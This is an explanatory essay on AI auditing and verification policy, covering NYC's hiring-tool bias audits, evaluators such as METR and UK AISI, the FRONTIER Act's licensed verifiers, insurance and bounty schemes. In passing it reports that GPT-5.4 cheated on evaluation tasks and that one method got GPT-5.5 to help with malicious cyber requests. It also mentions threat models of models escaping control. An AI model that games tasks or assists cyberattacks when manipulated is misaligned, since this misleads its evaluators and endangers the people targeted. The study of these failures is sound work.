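Some AI audits are already compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The employer hires the auditor, so the arrangement closely resembles a developer-pays audit, except that the client usually uses the software and may not have built it.

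*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audit covers only differences in how a tool treats people by race and gender. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share selected. For example, if a tool selected 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women would be 0.8. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool, though doing so might lead to a discrimination lawsuit.

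Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has used its broad discretion to decide that its software is exempt, or uses no such software.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 more, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also criticised how the department handled complaints and checked bias audits,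 and said it did too little to find violations itself. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Fines start at $500 for a first violation, so an employer who doubted that the city would notice had little reason to pay for an audit. The reviews found missing audits and weak enforcement, but they are not evidence that the auditors lied. Testing whether they did would mean repeating their calculations on the employers' data, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

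### Whether any auditor has softened a finding

No AI auditor has been publicly shown to have softened a finding to please a client. The closest example is METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR says it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced which removals from the report it resisted. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

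A careful researcher might drop a weak and marginal claim about anybody. Outsiders would need to know whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that flattered a company, but they cannot check because they have not seen what it left out. METR did volunteer this information, which an evaluator trying to hide a favour would probably not have done.

Evaluators have published many findings that were probably unwelcome to developers. METR warned about small rogue deployments before the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to help with the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test, and OpenAI described the result in its guidance. But these are only the findings that reached the public. If a fifth company had joined METR's pilot and quietly withdrawn after seeing its results, the public report would have looked the same.

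A softened finding would also be hard to recognise, because honest testers can reach very different answers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, by how long the task would take a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers stopped counting successes in which the model had cheated. When UK AISI raised the computing budget for a set of cyberattack tests tenfold, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could stop testing early or accept a narrower question, and would not have to invent a number, as auditors did in Gujarat.

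Apollo may want developers as customers, and METR needs them to keep inviting it in, so both evaluators have reasons to be lenient. Neither earns a bounty for finding problems, so they have little financial reason to invent them. Nobody has shown that leniency has done any harm, but this is only mildly reassuring, because nobody routinely repeats their tests and Apollo announced its move to for-profit status less than a year ago.

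## The FRONTIER Act and other plans for licensed private verifiers

METR and Apollo can examine a frontier developer only on terms the developer accepts. Under several recent plans, the government would license private bodies to check developers, and some versions would require developers to submit to the checks. These bodies are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In July 2026 six members of Congress sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would write IVOs into federal law.

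### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic first circulated the idea in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that legislators struggle to turn their goals for AI into technical rules, so they tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies. They add that many of those details are choices about values, and voters cannot hold a standards body to account for them.

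Hadfield and Clark propose that the government choose the outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. The government would then license private regulators that could show they achieve the outcome, and audit them afterwards. Every regulated company would have to hire one of them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between these regulators to produce better tools, such as software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. They doubt that governments would build such tools themselves.

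Private regulators under this plan could write requirements, check compliance and penalise violations, which is more power than any thief-taker had. Hadfield and Clark accept that the plan would not suit every case. It seems to work best where the government can count failures, as a bank regulator can count frauds. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would have to judge a verifier mostly by its methods.

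*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would confirm that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect them from tort suits, which seek damages for injury or loss, when customers misused their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient. He wants them to oversee the whole company, because individual models change almost every week.

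A careful developer would join if it thought the legal protection was worth the burden of being checked. A careless developer would gain even more from the protection if it could find a lenient body to certify it. People harmed by a wrongly certified model would then bear the loss, because they could sue the person who misused it but perhaps not the developer, which had the money to compensate them.

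When Ball wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, though he says the views are his own. Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation and backed a California bill based on similar ideas, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no corporate donations, according to its own *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It therefore has no obvious financial interest in the market it wants to create. But Fathom has spent two years developing the IVO model, so its claim that Congress and the leading AI companies are converging on that model should be treated with some caution.

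### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on those with higher revenues and AI spending. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending.

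Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

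The developer would then have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its own framework. The main rules for this audit are:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor gets access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. The developer may make the auditor read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
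- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A ban on pay tied to results would have outlawed the English conviction reward. It does less about the auditor's incentive when the developer pays for the audit, because the developer can pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds and still hire someone more agreeable the next year. The bill also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so an auditor that sold software to the developer, as Apollo might one day do, could argue that it was only a supplier.

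The audit would check only whether a company kept the promises in its framework. A company that promised little could easily pass, although a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. An IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

### What an IVO would do

Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and fixes achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The assessment would include models used only internally.

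This is a much vaguer goal than a low rate of fraud. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance that someone would use the same model to engineer a disease, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. Hadfield and Clark wanted accountable governments to make such trade-offs. The Under Secretary could narrow the question by setting requirements for assessments, but the sponsors would otherwise leave much of it to private assessors.

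Each assessment would go through these steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must do this at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended changes.
3. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

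Sending the report to both at once would prevent a developer from suppressing a finding after the IVO had submitted it. This is an improvement on voluntary evaluations, in which a company can sometimes withdraw before the public learns that it took part. But the bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, so the developer could still press for softer wording.

An IVO that learned that an earlier conclusion no longer held would have seven days to submit a new report. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

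### Who could punish a developer

The sponsors leave punishment to public officials. The US Attorney General could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, for example if it refused to show its records to an IVO. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could do the same.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

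An IVO would therefore gather evidence and give an opinion, but someone else would decide whether to act on it. In the most urgent cases, this gives developers a safeguard against a mistaken or malicious IVO, much as a sceptical jury gave some protection to the men John Waller accused.

A serious but not urgent problem might lead to no action. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer must respond to an IVO's recommendations and must not mislead the government about them, but the bill does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to make some changes compulsory through regulations. Otherwise, a developer could probably publish an unfavorable report, reject the advice and keep selling the model, as long as it still followed its own framework. Bad publicity might stop it, and so might the fear of lawsuits, because hiring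 an IVO does not protect a developer from being sued.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary could approve the application only if every part of the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO had submitted a misleading plan or lost its independence, or if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

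The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate changes, and the models failed because the developer did not make them.

This rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, because it cannot lose its licence over a weakness it reported if the developer ignored its sound advice. But a nervous IVO might be too strict and recommend expensive changes for every minor weakness, so that it could point to the right warning if something went wrong.

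The threat works only if failures are discovered. A lenient IVO could collect fees for years without a catastrophe, and it might be hard to show during that time that a model's risks had outweighed its benefits. If only two or three IVOs existed, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to close one, because its clients would need a replacement.

The bill would make an IVO immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some immunity, since a single lawsuit could cost an IVO far more than it had ever earned, and nobody might take the work without protection. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation without having to compensate anybody. The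 bill forbids an IVO to mislead knowingly in a report, but sets no fine for doing so.

The FRONTIER Act would ban mutual financial interests and pay tied to results only for the annual auditor. For IVOs, whose judgements matter more, it would leave conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and threats to their independence.

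### The bill's progress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One measure Saxena describes would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan records no committee vote on the Act.

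This Congress ends in early January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, it will expire, and a member of Congress will have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act revises a discussion draft that its sponsors released in June, the Great American AI Act, which also included IVOs. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have restricted state laws for three years and protected employees who reported wrongdoing. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law do not expire, and it has no section protecting whistleblowers, although any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially.

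### State laws and the limits on them

Connecticut has gone furthest, according to AI Frontiers. In spring 2026 it enacted a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court, but the company could still lose.

California's SB 813 would have gone further by letting developers earn a shield from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but in October News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) listed California among the places that want mandatory AI audits. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

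| Plan | Taking part | Who approves the verifiers | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Compulsory | Government | Permission to operate |
| Ball | Voluntary | Government | Protection from tort suits over customers' misuse |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory for very large developers | Under Secretary of Commerce | Compliance with the law, but no protection from suits |
| California SB 813 (failed) | Voluntary | State attorney general | A shield from tort liability |
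| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | State consumer-protection department | Some help in court |

The voluntary plans have to give companies a reason to join, and each offers some protection in court. This protection makes certification directly worth money, which makes a lenient verifier more attractive. Connecticut's smaller reward is safer in this respect, because a court could still find that a certified company had been careless, but it may also attract fewer companies.

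Illinois's SB 315 matters mainly because Congress might restrict it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related laws on frontier AI safety, and says the FRONTIER Act is aimed at such laws. Under the Act, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. Connecticut's pilot might survive, since a voluntary scheme arguably imposes no obligation. But a state could not require stricter audits of its own if the federal IVOs proved too lenient.

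### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls the plan "reverse federalism". Congress would copy recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then bar the states from acting. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, the government body that already tests models, which would give public testers a larger role. But the plan would also leave OpenAI with only one set of rules to follow and one legislature to persuade.

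In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and a White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

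The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs broad access to a developer's records and staff but would not place them inside the company permanently. Embedded evaluators might notice a problem months before the next assessment, but their independence would be harder to protect, as it would be under Apollo's similar plan.

Both companies would help to write the rules that bind them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to this after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that the new proposals had been received coolly outside the company. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, but the details still deserve suspicion, especially those about who can hire and dismiss the people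 checking it.

Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. For ordinary harms to people and property, it would rely on voluntary certification, encouraged by customers, insurers and clearer legal rules.

### Developers would choose their own verifiers

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same conflict of interest before the experiment.

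The FRONTIER Act does little about this choice. A very large developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO but appears free to pick whichever it likes. The bill doesn't limit how long an IVO may serve one developer or stop the developer from dismissing it after a harsh report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification. Germer also wants companies to keep records as events happen, because otherwise oversight begins too late.

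Supporters of IVOs reply that private experts know more than government officials, that they can update their methods faster than an agency can change its rules, and that a licence gives the government power over them.

The first reply is partly right, because legislators do understand frontier AI less well than the people who build it. But to license an IVO, the Under Secretary must be able to judge every part of its plan, and later to tell whether its methods have become obsolete. Expert panels could help, but a government with enough expertise to supervise IVOs could also do some of the testing itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does. The stronger version of the argument is that the government would need fewer staff to supervise a few IVOs than to examine every developer in depth.

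The speed of AI development is a better argument against detailed rules in statutes than against public testers, who, like private ones, can change their tests without waiting for a legislature. Private experts have trouble keeping up too. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

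Licensing is the strongest reply, because it gives the government a say over verifiers that it lacks over voluntary evaluators today. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If she sent a different IVO, without warning, to recheck a random sample of assessments, this would be quite like the rechecks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require her to do so.

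Competition is one of the main attractions of Hadfield and Clark's plan, but it may not improve private regulators much in the part of AI where mistakes would do the most harm. Very few companies can have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, so losing one client could ruin an IVO, and each IVO would know this when it wrote a report. Fathom itself concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification more naturally than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk.

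The Under Secretary could fix some of this without a new law, since the bill allows any rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs. She might assign IVOs to developers or require her approval before a developer dismisses one. A developer could challenge such rules in court by arguing that Congress left these choices to developers.

### Would insurers do better?

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer before setting a price. The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, but a lenient insurer could lose its own money by underestimating the danger, while the FRONTIER Act would protect a careless IVO from most lawsuits.

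The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives two reasons why insurers would try to make their clients safer. Safer clients make fewer claims, so an insurer can charge less and attract more customers. After selling a policy, the insurer also keeps any money it saves by preventing accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

Car crashes are common, which helps insurers learn which drivers are dangerous, and insurers can pay for almost any single crash. But the worst AI accidents would be rare and could cost more than any insurer owns.

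Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but if the insurance policy covers only the first $10 billion, the insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

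The insurer's managers might care even less than one would expect from these figures. They could collect premiums and bonuses for many years and leave the company before a disaster happened. In the worst case, the insurer might no longer function, and few people might survive to make claims.

Requiring larger policies would help only if insurers would sell them. If none would, a compulsory insurance law would amount to a ban on frontier AI, unless the government agreed to cover the largest losses. But a government guarantee would weaken insurers' reason to prevent those losses, which was the point of using insurers.

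Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients manage them, or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not built a way to verify their clients' security. They could price the risk but do little to reduce it.

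CSIS is mainly describing companies that use AI, and a law could give the insurers of frontier developers the same access that the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs. An insurer would still need experts to examine what it was shown, and might have to hire people who would otherwise work for an IVO.

Insurers probably have better incentives than IVOs chosen by developers when the harms are ordinary, because bad judgement would regularly lose them money through claims small enough for them to pay. They have little advantage when the harm is catastrophic, because an insurer that was wrong would lose its capital and an IVO would lose its licence, and either loss would be tiny compared with the damage.

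Congress could also combine the two by having the insurer choose and pay the IVO. The insurer would want to hear about problems, at least those that might lead to a claim it had to pay. For larger dangers, the IVO would still need to report directly to the government, because neither the developer nor the insurer would bear most of the harm from a missed violation.

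## Bounties for exposing AI violations

Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor's fee could not depend on what the audit found. A bounty scheme would instead pay only people who expose a violation, which makes it the closest AI proposal to the English conviction reward. The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the best-known scheme, lists the thief-taker among its models in his slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*.

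### Fines, insurance and bounty hunters

Hanson's essay *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* proposes changing how the state deals with almost all crime:

- Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine.
- Everyone would have to carry enough insurance to pay large fines. Insurers could offer lower premiums to clients who agreed to monitoring or other limits.
- Private bounty hunters would collect evidence and prosecute. The state would pay a bounty to a hunter who won a conviction.

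Legislators would still define crimes, and courts would still decide who was guilty. Hanson hopes that competition between hunters would break the "blue wall of silence", police officers' habit of protecting each other. A hunter could also earn a bounty by convicting another hunter.

The website Extinction Bounties applies bounties to research that might cause human extinction. In *The Goal*, it suggests fining people who train AI models more powerful than existing ones. Such projects need many chips and employees, and any employee could report the others. If each of 50 employees independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one reports is about 64 per cent. With 200 employees, it is about 98 per cent. The chance could be much lower at a company whose staff all believe in the project.

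Hanson would set the fine at roughly the harm done divided by the chance of catching the offender. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is an expected harm of $82 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the site considers a fine of $1 million for each person doing the work, which hunters could claim again each day the work continued. A company with 1,000 researchers could then owe $1 billion a day, which would probably be enough to stop it.

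### A $50 million fine

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* describes a hypothetical lab that secretly trains a dangerous model. The lab is fined $50 million, and the bounty hunter who exposes it receives $10 million of the fine.

Suppose the lab's insurer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a court will convict the lab. The insurer must charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected fines. If monitoring the lab's computers costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected fines fall to $250,000 and the total cost to $450,000, so the insurer has a good reason to insist on monitoring. This incentive is the most attractive part of the scheme, because it could let the scheme prevent violations as well as punish them.

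Suppose a hunter finds proof anyway and can collect $10 million by going to court, which would cost the insurer $50 million. Both would do better if the insurer paid him $15 million to keep quiet. English victims and thieves compounded felonies for the same reason, with the victim agreeing not to prosecute in return for payment or the stolen goods.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson argues that such deals would be hard to make. Another hunter might find the same evidence, and the first could keep demanding more money. The first hunter might also be bluffing about his evidence and recording the conversation to get proof. Hanson still thinks the law would have to ban these deals if the fine were more than about three times the bounty. In this example, the fine is five times the bounty.

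The government could remove the temptation by raising the bounty to $50 million, since the insurer would then gain nothing by outbidding it. But this would also make a successful false accusation five times as profitable. A bounty larger than the fine would be even worse, because a lab could break the law, have a friend report it and share the difference. The government therefore has to weigh the risk of hush money against the risk of false accusations when it sets the bounty.

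### Inventing or provoking a violation

Extinction Bounties argues that hunters would have little reason to make baseless claims because they would earn nothing without a conviction. But the English state also paid only for convictions, and thief-makers such as John Waller and the McDaniel gang still framed people. Paying only for convictions discourages accusations that a court will probably reject, but it doesn't discourage convincing lies.

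In his slides, Hanson's answer to invented evidence is to "Keep courts skeptical". But in his essay he suggests that competing bounty hunters would be less likely than state prosecutors to collude with judges, so courts might be able to drop juries and accept a lower standard of proof, which would weaken that safeguard.

He has two better answers. The first is that hunters would have to pay for any harm they caused, and rivals could earn money by exposing them. England offered no comparable reward for catching thief-makers, and Joseph Cox, the constable who caught the McDaniel gang, was unusual in trying. The second is that a lab, unlike the porter Joshua Kidden, who was hanged, would survive a wrongful fine and could keep looking for evidence to clear itself.

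A secret training run would be harder to invent than a highway robbery, since it should leave records of chips and electricity use. It might be easier to provoke a real violation:

- An employee could persuade a colleague to start a forbidden training run and then report it. If he paid the colleague $1 million and had an even chance of winning the $10 million bounty, he would make $4 million on average.
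- A hunter who saw a violation coming could wait for it to happen. Hanson admits this, and his ban on deals would make it worse by stopping the hunter from selling the insurer a warning. London officers had a similar reason to leave young thieves alone until they were worth £40.
- If the law punished a developer whose model helped with a dangerous task, a hunter could spend months coaxing the model into helping.

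Paying bounties to offenders who report their accomplices would let somebody recruit people into a crime in order to report them, as the McDaniel gang did at Deptford. In a story in Extinction Bounties' *The Gist*, a drug dealer and his two runners turn in their supplier, their customers and themselves, and share $1.7 million in bounties. They also get their own fines back because they supplied the evidence. *The Gist* presents this as an advantage because it would make criminals distrust each other. Hanson would pay no bounty when an offender quickly turned himself in, though the offender might get round this by using a friend as the bounty hunter.

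Extinction Bounties also says that the definition of forbidden AI development can stay "a little fuzzy". This is a mistake if bounty hunters depend on convictions for their income, because they would have a reason to test every unclear case in court. Extinction Bounties itself warns that a vague law with large fines could deter people from useful research, including work on AI safety.

### Why auditors might stop looking

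Paying auditors only for the violations they catch could fail even if every auditor were honest. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies that are racing to release a new AI system and are legally required to have an auditor. The government pays the auditors but cannot tell which are good.

Each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or cursory. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, but its costs exceed its fees by 1 unit of money per company. A cursory auditor breaks even but never catches an unsafe company.

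The companies see what kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is thorough. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 per cent chance of losing the prize to a disaster. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. It could offer a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 per company by default and take the money back if the auditor missed a violation. Putting these figures into the paper's formulas gives the following earnings per company:

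| What companies do | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cursory auditor | Default pay, thorough auditor | Default pay, cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, cursory auditors always do better than thorough ones. A larger bounty would not solve this. If the bounty were 5 units, a thorough auditor would earn 2 units from a company that was always unsafe. But companies would learn to behave safely around thorough auditors, who would then catch nobody and lose 1 unit on each audit. The auditors would give up, and the companies could go back to behaving unsafely.

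Default pay rewards an auditor for deterring violations as well as for catching them. In the bottom row, a thorough auditor now earns 0.2 and a cursory one earns nothing. The remedy is imperfect because a cursory auditor earns more than a thorough one when companies are always safe. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent and unsafe companies returned, but many auditors stayed thorough.

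These results assume that companies can judge their auditors, which seems plausible for a developer that works closely with one. They also assume that companies learn by copying more successful rivals. Paying auditors did less good when the market had only about ten companies, and there are few frontier developers.

The model also leaves out false accusations. Its auditors can only give up when they run out of violations, whereas the McDaniel gang manufactured crimes. Bova and colleagues warn separately that an auditor paid by bounty might fake or exaggerate a violation when companies were behaving safely.

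The most doubtful assumption is that the government discovers every violation an auditor misses. If it discovers only half, a cursory auditor keeps half its default pay on average, and the payment has to exceed 2 units, instead of 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile in the bottom row. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to exceed 10 units. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. Random rechecks like those in Gujarat could help, at least for tests that are cheap to repeat.

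In the model, a government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour than private auditors with the same detection rate. Private auditors still do better overall in the model because they tend to give up where the risk is low and society would gain from faster development, while the regulator stays thorough even there. Somebody who thinks the risk from frontier AI is high should find this a weak argument for private auditors.

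### Awards for reporting smuggled chips

The US government already pays some people who report violations. According to Extinction Bounties, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 insiders since 2011. The largest award, $279 million, went to someone who helped expose bribery by the telecoms company Ericsson. Michael Bawduniak received about $266 million under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government. He had spent seven years documenting payments that the drug company Biogen used to influence doctors.

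These cases show that insiders with good evidence do come forward under such schemes, but not how many would have done so for smaller awards or how much wrongdoing the awards prevented. Extinction Bounties also uses two of the largest payouts as examples.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar programme for AI chips, which smugglers have been sending to China despite US export controls. An informant would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine if the government collected more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation by their employers.

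Foreigners could claim awards too. The IAPS policy brief *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* says this matters because most export violations happen abroad. It mentions that an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in March 2025 over $390 million worth of AI servers. The case supports the idea that insiders know about smuggling, but it also shows that some will report it without an American award.

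A House committee sent its version of the bill to the full House on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its version unanimously in May, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced. The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law by early December. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

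According to Lawfare, the programme would follow the SEC's model, in which officials investigate a report and collect the penalty before paying the informant. In the English system, a thief-taker's own oath could convict a man, whereas a tip about smuggled chips would only start an inquiry. Officials could then look for shipping records, bank transfers and the chips themselves, and they would not receive a share of the award. An innocent company might suffer an unpleasant investigation, but an informant's word alone should not be enough to get it fined.

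The informant would still be paid only if the government collected a fine, so he might plant documents or exaggerate. He could also arrange an illegal sale through a middleman and report the buyer, so officials would have to find out who had arranged the sale. Because the award is a share of the fine, he might let the smuggling grow before reporting it, though a colleague could report it first.

Relying on officials also means that violations will go unpunished if the officials are too busy or uninterested to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, had a budget of $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year. IAPS points out that a penalty in just one of the large smuggling cases could have exceeded that budget, and expects the programme to bring in more than it costs.

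Congress could add similar awards to the FRONTIER Act. If an employee's report led to $30 million in penalties, an award of 10 to 30 per cent would be worth $3 million to $9 million. Awards would work best for clear violations, such as hiding records from an IVO, and less well for disputes about whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks.

### Private lawsuits for penalties

Legislators in several American states have considered letting private people sue over violations of AI laws. Some versions would let a plaintiff collect a fixed penalty without showing that the violation caused harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (2025), written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue that such lawsuits would mainly enrich lawyers. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm best known for defending companies, so they have an interest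 in the question, but the problem they describe is real.

Their main example is an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, which set penalties of $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced possible damages of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without proper disclosures. That is about $1.8 million per employee, far more than any plausible harm from using a fingerprint to log in at work.

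Companies often settle such cases because fighting them costs too much. A lawyer with a weak claim can therefore make money without convincing a court, whereas a thief-taker had to persuade a jury to collect his reward. Goldberg and Hansen prefer to leave penalties to public officials, who usually investigate before they sue and can give a company time to fix an honest mistake. California's attorney general said that 75 per cent of the companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law then complied.

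Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study that found an average payout of $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for lawyers. This comparison is misleading because the plaintiffs' figure seems to be per person and the lawyers' figure per case. If 50,000 people each received $506, the total would be about $25 million.

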